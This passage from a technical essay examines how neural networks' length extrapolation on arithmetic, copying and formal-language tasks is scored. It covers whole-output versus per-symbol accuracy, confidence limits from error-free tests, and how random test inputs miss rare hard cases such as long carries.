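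If the repeated item came halfway through and there were no other mistakes, whole-output accuracy would count the copy as a failure. About half the items would match the original position by position. About 75% of the bits would match, because each item is eight random bits and half the bits in a misplaced item match by chance. Deleting the repeated item would fix everything except the missing last item. The picture shows more about what went wrong than any of these scores, because it suggests that the network lost its place in memory but kept the contents. However, one picture per length can't show how often this happens.

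A related task required the network to copy a sequence a given number of times and then write an end marker. When asked for more than the ten repetitions used in training, the neural Turing machine still copied fairly accurately, but it wrote an end marker after every repetition from the twelfth on. It therefore failed the task only if the marker counts as part of the answer.

Joulin and Mikolov reported the percentage of string lengths that a network handled. In their simplest task, the network reads a stream of strings, each made of a random number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and predicts the next symbol at every step. The network can't know when the a's will stop, but once the first b appears, the remaining b's and the start of the next string are certain. Joulin and Mikolov scored only these predictable symbols. In one example with six a's, the network gave the first b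 a probability of only 10%, and this did not count against it. The rule is fair because even a perfect counter would otherwise lose points.

The networks were trained on lengths below 20 and tested on lengths up to 60, so one that had learned nothing beyond the training lengths could still score 33.3%. A network with lists for memory scored exactly that on strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers. The LSTM scored 68.3% on a similar task with four letters, but if it handled all the training lengths, it solved only 21 of the 40 new ones, or about half. On the same assumption, the stack network's 43.3% on its hardest counting task, before its stack actions were rounded, means it solved 6 of the 40. However, a pattern like equal numbers of a's and b's has only one string for each length, so one test per length covers far more of the possible inputs than it would in addition.

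Grefenstette and colleagues reported two scores. Coarse accuracy is the same as whole-output accuracy:

coarse = (number of sequences entirely right) / (number of sequences)

Fine accuracy gives credit for the part of each answer before the first mistake:

fine = (1 / number of sequences) × Σ (cᵢ / tᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of correct symbols before the first mistake in sequence i, and tᵢ is the length of the correct answer, including its end marker. Fine accuracy is stricter than per-symbol accuracy because it doesn't count any symbols after the first mistake. If the only wrong symbol in a copy is in the middle, its fine score is about 0.5, even if 99% of its symbols are right.

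| Task and network | Coarse, training lengths | Fine, training lengths | Coarse, longer sequences | Fine, longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, four-layer LSTM | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Reversing, eight-layer LSTM | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Swapping neighbouring symbols, LSTM with queue | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

On longer copying problems, the four-layer LSTM copied half of a sequence on average before its first mistake, but it finished only 1% of sequences correctly. If a mistake were equally likely at every position, a model that averaged half would finish about 20% of sequences correctly. The LSTM finished far fewer, so mistakes must have become more likely as the copy went on. It probably copied as much as it could hold, roughly 50 symbols, and then lost the rest.

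The swapping task shows that a score can rise with sequence length while the flaw stays the same. The queue network handled the pairs correctly until the last two symbols, which it got wrong in about half of the sequences. Its coarse score was 0.55 for both ranges of sequence length. Its fine score rose from 0.94 to 0.98 because two symbols are a smaller part of a longer sequence.

### Wrong bits and wrong products

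Freivalds and Liepins plotted per-symbol accuracy for their five improved Neural GPUs and counted the products with at least one wrong bit. When multiplying 2000-bit numbers, all five exceeded 90% per-symbol accuracy and two exceeded 99%. A 4000-bit product contains 400 wrong bits on average at 90% accuracy, and 40 at 99%.

Counting wrong products showed that many of the long answers contained errors, but the best network got only 19 of 1024 products wrong at this length, a whole-output accuracy of 98.1%. If errors were independent, a network would need an error rate of about 5 bits in a million to reach that score. Based on this sample, the best network's true share of wrong products is probably between 1.2% and 2.9%.

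Most of the five networks also made a few mistakes on short problems, sometimes even on problems from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins could not explain these mistakes, which would be easy to miss in a per-symbol score close to 100%. They accepted that the networks' accuracy would be fine in other fields, but they thought that learning an algorithm meant handling inputs of any length "without a single error". They suggested that training more networks might produce a perfect one.

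Kaiser and Sutskever's best network still multiplies better than the new design, since it made no observed errors at 2000 bits. But the new design appears much more reliable from run to run, and per-symbol accuracy helps show this. If five networks all have a whole-output accuracy of zero, that score can't distinguish one that gets 99% of bits right from one that guesses. Per-symbol accuracy doesn't measure how close a product is to the right number, though, because an error in the highest bit changes the product far more than an error in the lowest.

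Accuracy depends on what counts as a symbol, too. Freivalds and Liepins also trained their design to multiply 5-digit decimal numbers, with each digit written as four bits. Two of five networks had less than 1% error on 50-digit numbers. Their definition of accuracy implies that this is the error per bit. If so, and if errors were independent, a network with close to 1% error would get about 4% of the decimal digits and 98% of the products wrong.

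### What a test without errors shows

A perfect score on whole answers is also a perfect score on single symbols, so changing the measure cannot make Kaiser and Sutskever's result look worse. How much the result proves depends on the number of test problems, m. A network that fails on a fraction p of all problems has probability (1 − p)^m of solving m random ones without a mistake, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/m. After a perfect score, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network's error rate is below about 3/m, which is 3% for 100 problems and 0.03% for 10,000. Kaiser and Sutskever did not publish the number of problems, so nobody can calculate this limit for their table.

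Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining trial results, warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed.

The limit applies to whole answers. A thousand flawless 4000-bit products count as a thousand tests, even though they contain 4 million correct bits, because errors cluster. The limit also assumes that the experimenter chose the network before seeing its results on the test problems. If someone tests 729 networks on the same m problems and reports one that made no mistakes, the 95% limit rises to about 9.6/m.

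The limit also holds only for problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Grefenstette and colleagues used 1000 sequences per test, so a network that made no mistakes has an error rate below 0.3% for the whole mixture of lengths from 65 to 128. On copying, there were only about 16 sequences of each length, so the limit for length 128 alone is about 17%. The limit is also a poor guide to rare hard cases, such as sums with long carries.

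Whole-output accuracy is a less demanding test when the answer is short, even if the question is long. Price and colleagues trained a Neural GPU on binary arithmetic expressions of 41 symbols. On expressions of 201 symbols it got 30% entirely right, but one of those correct answers was only 11 bits long.

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, including true-or-false formulas and arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. Every answer is a single symbol, so per-symbol and whole-output accuracy are the same. They trained the models on one and two levels of nesting, then tested them on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. They reported 100% accuracy at every depth, on expressions of up to 41,389 symbols.

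By the 3/m rule, the error rate at any one depth is below about 3%. The average error rate over all 2800 problems of one type is below about 0.1%, though all of the remaining errors could fall at a single depth. The true-or-false answers also check the intermediate steps only weakly. If one side of an "and" is false, the result is false regardless of the other side, so a mistake the network makes on the other side goes unnoticed.

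Besides testing their trained networks, Ito and colleagues proved that a version with hand-set weights correctly evaluates true-or-false formulas of any depth. They describe the trained networks as generalizing perfectly at arbitrary depth, which neither the tests nor the proof establishes. The trained networks learned the same rule for counting brackets as the hand-built one, but often had different weights in the part that combines symbols within a bracket. Someone could probably settle the claim for each trained network by checking its weights. The network works on the innermost brackets at every step, and in true-or-false formulas these can take only about ten forms, few enough to test them all.

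## Random test inputs and the hard cases they leave out

A 2000-bit addition is a hundred times as long as a 20-bit one, but if the bits are random, the carries are hardly longer. Long carries are the hard part of addition, so a network can get nearly every long random sum right without having learned to carry over long distances.

### How far carries travel in random sums

Each column of a binary addition holds two bits, and there are three cases:

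- Two 1s always produce a carry into the next column.
- Two 0s never do, so a carry that arrives there stops.
- A 0 and a 1 produce a carry only if one arrives.

With random bits, these cases have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A carry chain is a stretch of neighbouring columns through which one carry passes. A chain of at least k columns, including the one where it starts, needs a column with two 1s and then k − 1 columns with unequal bits. The probability that one starts at a given column is

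(1/4) × (1/2)^(k − 1) = 2^−(k + 1)

An addition of n-bit numbers has n − k + 1 columns where such a chain could start, so it contains (n − k + 1) / 2^(k + 1) such chains on average. When this average is small, it nearly equals the probability that the addition contains at least one. For 2000-bit numbers and chains of 20 or more, the average is 1981 / 2,097,152, so about one addition in 1,060 contains such a chain.

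Each additional column halves the probability of a chain, so doubling the length of the numbers makes the longest chain only about one column longer.

| Bits per number | Typical longest chain | Additions with a chain of 10 or more | 20 or more | 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.1 million | none |
| 200 | 7 | 9% | 1 in 11,600 | 1 in 12.6 million |
| 2000 | 10 | 62% | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 1.1 million |
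| 1,000,000 | 19 | over 99.9% | 38% | 1 in 2,150 |

The longest carry chain in a random 2000-bit addition would usually fit inside a 20-bit training example. Even with million-bit numbers, most random additions have no chain longer than 19 bits. If every bit in Kaiser and Sutskever's 200,000 training problems was equally likely to be 0 or 1, about 320 of the problems contained a chain of 10 or more bits, about three contained one of 15 or more, and almost certainly none contained one of 20.

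Suppose a network handles every carry chain of up to 20 columns but fails on all longer ones. It would still get 99.95% of random 2000-bit additions right and have a 62% chance of solving 1000 of them without a mistake. By the 3/m rule, an experimenter would need about 6,400 random problems to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. A single structured input, a problem built to need a particular hard step, would be enough to show the failure. For example, adding 1 to a binary number made of thirty 1s needs a carry through 30 columns.

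Long random additions do test other abilities. When the two numbers arrive one after the other, a network has to match bits that are 2001 positions apart in a 2000-bit problem, and a Neural GPU has to keep its internal values accurate for 4001 steps. Kaiser and Sutskever's LSTM with attention already failed on a quarter of problems at 25 bits, where random carries are hardly longer than at 20, so something other than carrying must have gone wrong. Their Neural GPU passed this part of the test, but they don't mention any special selection of test numbers. If they drew the numbers at random, its perfect scores on addition provide little evidence about long carries.

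### Neural GPUs on long carries

Price and colleagues tested Neural GPUs on addition problems designed to contain long carries. Networks that met the study's 99% criterion on long random problems typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 binary places.

After training that included problems with long carries, networks usually got carries of length 20 right, but not carries of length 30. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in them could travel further than that. The networks ran enough steps to handle the longer carries, because a Neural GPU runs more steps on longer inputs and a carry can move at least one place per step. They had apparently learned to move a carry a limited distance rather than as far as necessary.

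Long carries are even rarer in decimal addition. A column starts a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time, and passes along an incoming carry only if they add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. A chain of at least k columns therefore starts at a given column with probability 0.45 × 0.1^(k − 1). When two random 100-digit numbers are added, the longest chain is typically two columns, and about one such addition in 24,000 has a chain of seven or more.

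Price and colleagues graded their 1121 decimal addition networks by the number of carries at which the error rate passed 50%. That number was 7 to 9 for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, and almost no networks fell in between. About 1% of all the networks reached at least 52 carries, and the best reached 112.

The networks usually broke down at about the carry length where random training data contain almost no examples. A set of 200,000 random decimal problems of up to 20 digits should contain about five with a carry chain of six or more, and on average less than one with a chain of seven or more. The same number of binary problems should contain about one with a chain of 16 or more, and the binary networks broke down at around 20. If Price and colleagues used about as much training data as Kaiser and Sutskever, most of their networks learned carries about as long as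 the ones in their training data. The 5.5% carried further than any 20-digit problem requires, so training sometimes produced something closer to the general rule.

But random problems can't identify these better networks. A network that fails on every chain of eight or more gets only about one in 240,000 random 100-digit additions wrong. If the same percentages held in a search over 729 networks, about 40 would belong to the better group. Ranking all 729 by their scores on long random sums would not pick out those 40 unless those 40 also made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

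Training more networks and testing them on long carries would eventually find better ones, but very slowly. Price and colleagues found that the carry lengths of the better networks roughly followed a power law, and estimated that reaching 1000 digits would take 200 million trials. They call this a rough extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on how one draws the curve. Two of their published points are 5% of networks reaching 33 digits or more and 1% reaching 52 or more. A power law through these points has an exponent of ln 5 / ln(52/33), or about 3.5. At that rate, about 3 networks in 10 million would reach 1000 digits, so finding one would take 3 or 4 million trials. Both estimates extend the curve to about nine times the best network's length, and the search is impractical under either.

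These failures are too rare to matter to someone who adds random numbers, but many real sums aren't random. A counter that goes from 999,999,999 to 1,000,000,000 needs a carry through nine columns, which is long enough to make most of the 1121 networks fail.

### Easy products that random tests never include

Long carries also caused errors in multiplication. Price and colleagues tested a network that had less than 1% error on random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers. It failed much more often on pairs whose product was 10^100 or 10^100 − 1, and on very symmetric numbers.

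The networks also failed on some of the easiest multiplications. Price and colleagues put 99 zeros in front of single-digit numbers to make them as long as 100-digit numbers. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly without the zeros, but with them it gave a number more than 50 digits long that ended in 14. It still got 3 × 5 right with the zeros. Another network, which they chose at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits.

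Only one in 10 billion random 100-digit numbers starts with even ten zeros, so a random test would almost certainly miss this flaw. The network had learned to multiply numbers with varied digits and few leading zeros, and a long string of zeros was as different from those cases as a very long carry.

Networks with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, and Price and colleagues concluded that averaging several networks removes these errors, though they give no figures for the averaged networks. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them. Kaiser and Sutskever observed that groups of five networks almost always extrapolated perfectly on binary tasks. Averaging can correct mistakes that only one or two of the five make, but such a group can still fail on inputs where all five share a weakness.

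These experiments don't show that the network behind the 2015 table had the same flaws. Price and colleagues trained new networks, some of them much larger, and most of the failures they describe in detail are in decimal arithmetic, while the table covers binary numbers. The 2015 network could have been one of the few that can carry over long distances, but the published scores aren't evidence of this, because those networks would have scored hardly any better on random sums.

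### Do carries explain transformers' mistakes?

Two studies of addition in transformers seem to disagree about whether carries matter. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on random sums and on sums with the longest possible carry chain. In 381 + 619 = 1000, for example, the carry passes through every column.

They also varied the order in which the network writes its answer. In the usual order, the first digit can depend on a carry from the far right, so the network has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. In random sums, though, looking at the next three columns is enough 99.9% of the time, because nine columns out of ten determine whether they produce a carry without any information from further right. In reversed order, the network writes the last digit first and needs only the current column and the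 carry from the previous one.

The networks also received index hints, labels that show which digits belong in the same column. With these hints, networks using either digit order extrapolated to longer random sums. On sums with the longest possible carries, networks using the reversed order still extrapolated well, but those using the usual order did not extrapolate at all. Someone who tested only random sums would have concluded that both orders worked.

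Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got networks to extrapolate with digits in the usual order by changing the training data. They first picked a carry-chain length at random, from zero to the full length of the numbers, and then picked a sum with a chain of that length. Networks trained this way extrapolated even to the hardest sums, a better result than Price and colleagues got by adding hard cases to the Neural GPU's training. The difference could come from the type of network, the index hints or the even spread of chain lengths, and the two studies don't separate these causes. The increase in length was also modest in the reversed-order experiments, where most runs needed training on more than 40 digits to perfectly solve 50-digit sums with the longest carries.

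Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100 digits, mostly written in reversed order with index hints. They found almost equal numbers of mistakes with and without a carry and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle. They gave this as their reason for training on random sums rather than structured ones.

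The count shows that ordinary carries caused no special trouble. About half the columns in a random decimal sum receive a carry, so we would expect an even split if carries made no difference. But the count can't show what happens with long carries, because the test sums were also random and almost never contained them. Among the 1000 test sums at length 100, the expected number with a carry chain of seven or more is about 0.04. The conclusion is probably right for reversed order, but the better evidence is from the other study, where reversed addition passed the test with the longest carries.

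The mistakes also suggest that carries were not the main cause. After leaving out two runs with accuracy near zero, Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that over 90% of the errors in wrong 100-digit answers were single-digit mistakes, spread fairly evenly over the positions. Losing a carry partway through a long chain would usually make several consecutive digits wrong.

For the usual order, their best design got worse beyond 60 digits, and they do suggest that longer carries exceeded its capacity. This explanation doesn't fit well with random test sums, because long carries are rare at both lengths. Only about 3% of random 60-digit sums have a carry chain of four or more columns, compared with 4% of 100-digit sums. Carries could explain a large drop only if the network had also become worse at handling short carries.

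### Remembering a single bit

The carry in binary addition is a one-bit memory. Two 1s set it to 1, two 0s set it to 0, and unequal bits leave it unchanged. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of memory by itself in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Their test strings are lists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and "read" must be followed by the stored bit.

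All the training and test strings were 512 symbols long. Liu and colleagues changed only how common each instruction was. In the training strings, 80% of the instructions were "ignore", with the rest divided equally between "write" and "read". One set of hard test strings had 98% "ignore" instructions, which put long gaps between writing and reading. The other set had only 10%, so the stored bit changed often.

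On 1000 ordinary test strings with 26,508 reads, the transformers made no mistakes, except in a few runs that had not finished learning. On both kinds of hard strings, they made occasional, irregular mistakes. The ordinary test contained almost none of the hard cases. On average, the whole test set should contain less than one read with no write among the 100 instructions before it. In the strings with 98% "ignore" instructions, about a quarter of reads are of this kind.

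A single-layer LSTM got every read right on the hard strings in all 100 runs, after training on a twentieth as many examples. The hard strings were therefore a fair test that a small network could pass. They also distinguished between two designs that looked equally good on ordinary strings.

Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers to find a way to prevent these errors. Some changes to the training method reduced the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none reliably eliminated them. Training on a mixture that included both kinds of hard strings worked best by far, with no detected errors in 6 of 25 runs. As with the balanced carries, training on the hard cases makes the network more reliable, but those cases can no longer be used to test whether it can handle unfamiliar inputs.

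### Strings that are almost right

When the task is to accept or reject a string, the hard cases are usually strings that break the rule by a single symbol. Random wrong strings tend to break it in many places, so a network can reject them without having learned the exact rule.

Lan and colleagues later compared an older test with the one on equal numbers of a's and b's that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav ran in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained two networks on strings with up to 100 a's. One was an LSTM, and the other used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

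Beyond 256 a's, the LSTM rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one extra b. It had learned to count, but slightly inaccurately, as if it added 0.99 for each a and subtracted 0.98 for each b. The GRU network made errors even at lengths it had trained on. Starting at 39 a's, it accepted strings with one extra b, and starting at 98, it also accepted strings with two. But it still accepted correct strings with up to 198 a's, almost twice the training maximum, so it would have appeared to extrapolate if the test had included only correct strings.

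Weiss and colleagues also scored both networks on 1000 strings with nearly equal counts, where each count was at most two away from a shared number between 0 and 200. The LSTM scored 100% and the GRU network 87.0%. If every difference was equally likely, a network that rejected every string would have scored about 80%, because about that share had unequal counts. The test also missed the LSTM's flaw, because no count reached 256. Exposing an error that builds up slowly requires long strings as well as nearly equal counts.

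In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built tests for 1800 regular languages to measure the effect of near misses on a much larger scale. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, such as all strings that contain "aa". The training strings had 20 to 29 symbols. Each language had four test sets, one random and one adversarial at that length, and one of each at 31 to 50 symbols. The adversarial strings came in pairs that differed by a single edit, only one of which was in the language.

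Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 networks of four types. The table shows their average accuracy. Half of the strings in every test belonged to the language, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test strings | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Long | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on adversarial strings and by about 5 on longer strings. Length may still matter more than this suggests, because the longest test strings were less than twice as long as the longest training strings, while the Neural GPU experiment increased length a hundredfold. But the results do show that networks can score well on longer random strings and much worse on adversarial ones. GRU networks scored 97.6% on short random strings and 96.6% on long ones, which looks like nearly perfect extrapolation. On adversarial strings they scored about 85% at both lengths,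 so they had applied an imperfect rule to longer strings almost unchanged.

All these tests depend on someone knowing where a network is likely to fail. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found failures by searching the network itself. Their program builds a small finite-state machine meant to behave like the network and compares it with a rough map of the network's internal states. Wherever the two disagree, the program runs a string through the network to see which is right, then corrects the machine or refines the map. The network often gets these strings wrong.

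Weiss and colleagues tried this on an LSTM that had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In 1.6 seconds the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and it soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" too. A search with random strings found no new disagreement between network and machine in 400 seconds. On another network, trained to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepted and random sampling missed.

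The method can find errors but can't show that there are none, because the machine and the map can match while both differ from the network. It also slows down badly when a network's behaviour is complicated. On the email network, it ran out of time before building an accurate machine, although by then it had found several of the network's mistakes.

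## How far beyond training the tests went

In the early extrapolation experiments, the longest length tested often depended on the software or on the size of a memory, and sometimes the papers gave no reason for it.

| Network and task | Longest in training | Longest in testing | Ratio | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing machine, copying | 20 items | 120 items | 6 | memory had 128 locations |
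| Neural Turing machine, repeated copying | 10 items, 10 repeats | 20 items or 20 repeats | 2 | none given |
| Stack-augmented network, counting and addition | 19 letters or digits | 60 letters or digits | about 3 | none given |
| Neural stack and queue | 64 symbols | 128 symbols | 2 | none given |
| Neural GPU, addition and multiplication | 20 bits | 2000 bits | 100 | technical limits of the software |

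Graves and colleagues explained in a footnote that their network began to overwrite earlier items once all 128 memory locations were full. Kaiser and Sutskever wrote that their Neural GPU extrapolated perfectly "at least as far as we were able to test". Grefenstette and colleagues said they started their test range at 65 symbols so that no test sequence could have appeared in training, but they didn't explain why it ended at 128. Joulin and Mikolov gave no reason for stopping at 60.

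The ratios can't be used to rank the networks, because extra length makes some tasks harder than it makes others. Copying 120 items takes six times as much memory as copying 20, but the carries in a long random sum are hardly longer than those in a short one. A low ratio does make a test easy to pass. If Kaiser and Sutskever had stopped testing at twice the training length, for example, the stack-augmented network would probably have looked nearly perfect at addition.

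### Where failure begins

A score at a single long length can't show where a network starts to fail, or whether it fails gradually or suddenly. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) trained networks to carry out two sorting procedures step by step and tested them on 30 random arrays at each length. These are the results for the standard networks, which served as a baseline for an improved design.

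| Array length | Quicksort, trained on length 5 | Bubble sort, trained on lengths 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 87% |
| 8 | not run | 7% |
| 15 | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | 30% | not run |
| 30 | 3% | not run |
| 70 | 0% | 0% |

The bubble sort network broke down as soon as the arrays were longer than its training examples, while the quicksort network still sorted 60% of arrays at three times its training length. At length 70, both networks did equally badly. If the test had ended at length 7, the quicksort network would have had a perfect score.

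Networks don't always get worse as problems get larger. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, Janez Aleš (2016) retrained the neural Turing machine on copying and tested it on 10,000 random sequences at each of the original lengths. It made no mistakes at lengths 10, 20 and 30, but got 13 sequences wrong at length 50 and 36 wrong at length 120, each by a single bit.

The network got between three and four bits per million wrong at both of the longer lengths, so the longest sequences failed more often mainly because they contain more bits. At the same rate, the test at length 30 should have turned up about eight mistakes, so the flaw probably first appears somewhere between 30 and 50 items. None of the copies had the repeated item that Graves and colleagues found at length 120. Aleš describes the results as representative but doesn't say how many training runs there were,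 so we can't tell from them how often training produces such a network.

In the repeated copying task, the network trained on up to 10 items and 10 repeats, then had to write 10 or 20 items up to 20 times.

| Items | Repeats | Faulty outputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 78 |
| 20 | 20 | 104 |
| 10 | 20 | 4418 |

The network failed on 44% of the problems with 10 items and 20 repeats, but on only 1% of those with twice as many items. Someone who tested only the largest problems would have reported 99% accuracy and missed the failures on smaller ones. A network's horizon is the greatest length up to which it passes at every length tested. It is therefore more informative than the greatest length at which the network passes.

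### Counting brackets up to length 1000

In a string of balanced brackets, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. To tell whether such a string is complete, a network has to count the brackets that are still open. In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 brackets, tested them on strings of up to 100, and concluded that LSTMs can learn to count in this way.

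El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the experiment and added 100 strings of length 1000. They tested ten LSTMs, ten GRU networks, and ten simple recurrent networks with rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The ten rectified linear networks were the best of 30, because many never learned the task. A string counted as correct only if the network's output was correct after every bracket.

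| Network | New strings of 2–50 | Strings of 52–100 | Average position of first mistake at length 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 917 |
| Rectified linear | 97.5% | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | 473 |

None of the LSTMs got any strings of length 1000 right. Only one rectified linear network did, and it got 4% of them right.

The average of 917 doesn't mean the LSTMs could handle strings of 900 brackets. A counter that has drifted slightly gives a wrong answer only when the true count is close to zero, and in a long string the count may not return to zero until near the end. When El-Naggar and colleagues tried a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end. Their counters had reached zero too early, because each closing bracket subtracted slightly more than an opening bracket added.

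A simple model shows why the test up to length 100 missed this. Suppose an opening bracket adds 1 to the counter, a closing bracket subtracts 1 + d, and the network treats the string as complete when the counter falls below one half. Just before the last bracket of a string of length L, the true count is 1, but the counter has dropped by an extra d for each of the L/2 − 1 closing brackets so far. The network therefore fails if

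d × (L/2 − 1) > 1/2, or d > 1/(L − 2)

In this model, a network fails at length L if its mismatch is above about 1/L, which is 1% at length 100 and 0.1% at length 1000. A network with a mismatch of 0.5% would pass every test up to length 100 and fail on every string of length 1000. Passing at one length therefore doesn't show that a network can count at every length, which requires a mismatch of exactly zero.

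The errors of real LSTMs also depend on how deeply the brackets are nested. To count exactly, an LSTM would need some of its internal values to reach the limits of their range, but El-Naggar and colleagues rarely saw this happen. Longer training didn't solve the problem.

The networks' training loss, a measure of how far their outputs are from the right answers, partly predicted where they would fail on longer strings. Across 60 saved versions of the LSTMs, differences in loss on strings of 52 to 100 brackets explained 59% of the variation in where the first mistake occurred at length 1000. Accuracy was far less useful, because all ten finished LSTMs scored at least 99.8% on the shorter strings.

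The 2019 result was correct for the lengths tested, and counting correctly at twice the training length is still extrapolation. But the result didn't show that LSTMs can count without limit.

### Different end points for the same task

Lan and colleagues collected published tests on simple formal languages. For each network, they listed the longest strings in training and the longest on which it met its paper's criterion. The table gives some of their entries, including the LSTM tests that Gers and Schmidhuber published in 2001, and adds the ratios. Lengths are given as the number of times each letter occurs for strings of letters, and as the total length for strings of brackets.

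| Language | Test | Network | Training | Testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | Gers and Schmidhuber | LSTM | 30 | 1000 | 33 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | Joulin and Mikolov | stack-augmented | 19 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | 100 | 256 | 2.6 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Gers and Schmidhuber | LSTM | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |
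| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | Weiss and colleagues | LSTM | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Balanced brackets | Suzgun and colleagues | LSTM | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Balanced brackets | El-Naggar and colleagues | rectified linear | 50 | 1000 | 20 |

For the same language, the ratio of test length to training length ranges from 2.6 to 33. The test lengths are also not directly comparable. Joulin and Mikolov stopped testing at 60, and their network might have succeeded at greater lengths. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM had started to accept wrong strings by 256. El-Naggar and colleagues' figure of 1000 comes from the one network that got 4% of the strings right, so it is little evidence that the network had learned the language.

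To make results comparable, Lan and colleagues proposed an index called BLISS (Benchmark for Language Induction from Small Sets). It rewards networks that pass a large test after training on little data. For a network design A, a language L and a baseline size of 10^N strings, the index is

B(A, L) = the largest b for which A, trained on 10^N / b strings, passes on 10^N × b test strings

As b increases, the training set shrinks and the test set grows by the same factor, so the test set is b² times as large as the training set. The test strings are the next ones in order of length after the longest training string.

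When the task is equal numbers of a's and b's and N = 3, a design that learns from 500 strings and passes on 2000 has an index of at least 2. If the longest training string has 17 a's, the test covers strings with every number of a's from 18 to 2017. A design that learns from 250 strings and passes on 4000 has an index of at least 4. The rule for choosing test strings prevents the experimenter from stopping at a convenient length.

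But the same index score can reflect very different amounts of extrapolation. Lan and colleagues gave a score of 10 to networks that trained on up to 20 a's and passed on up to 10,020, about 500 times as many. One network also scored 10 on strings of a's and b's followed by as many c's as a's and b's combined, but it trained on strings with up to 20 of a letter and was tested on only up to 120 a's and 120 b's. This language has many strings of each length, so 10,000 test strings cover a much smaller range of lengths.

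The difference is even greater for brackets. There are 4862 balanced strings of 18 brackets, so if the longest training string had 16, a test on 2000 strings would not reach strings of 20. An index of 2 on this language is therefore almost no evidence of performance on long strings.

Lan and colleagues tested four designs: an LSTM, an LSTM with a stack, a small version of the neural Turing machine, and very small networks found by evolutionary search. They used training sets of 1000, 500, 250 and 100 strings, so the highest possible score was 10. Each cell gives the score when a network was allowed to get up to 0.5% of the predictable symbols wrong, followed by the score when it had to get all of them right. For brackets, which have no predictable symbols, they applied these two error margins to the probabilities that the networks gave to permitted and forbidden symbols.

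| Language | LSTM | LSTM with stack | Small neural Turing machine | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 10 / below 1 | 10 / below 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | below 1 / below 1 | 2 / below 1 | 10 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 |
| Equal a's, b's, c's and d's | below 1 / below 1 | 1 / below 1 | 4 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 |
| As many c's as a's and b's together | below 1 / below 1 | 10 / below 1 | 4 / below 1 | 4 / 4 |
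| One kind of bracket | below 1 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Two kinds of bracket | below 1 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 | below 1 / below 1 |

The half per cent margin greatly affects the scores. The 2000 test strings with 18 to 2017 a's contain about 2 million predictable symbols. A network that keeps predicting b's gets only the end of each string wrong, which is 2000 mistakes, or 0.1%. It is well within the margin without having learned to count. When no mistakes are allowed, the LSTM's score on this language drops from the maximum to below 1, and only the evolved networks keep all their scores.

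Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their index, like any finite test, can't identify a network that is right on every string. They tested their best evolved counter up to 35,000 a's, found no mistakes, and stopped because the runs took too long. Going further would require analyzing the network itself.

### Inferring a procedure from a network's memory

Graves and colleagues had taken a step in this direction by watching how the neural Turing machine used its memory. They wrote that they believed its method for copying could be summarised in a short piece of pseudocode:

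1. Move to a starting location in memory.
2. Write each incoming item at the current location, then move on by one.
3. When the input ends, return to the starting location.
4. Read and output the item at the current location, move on by one, and repeat.

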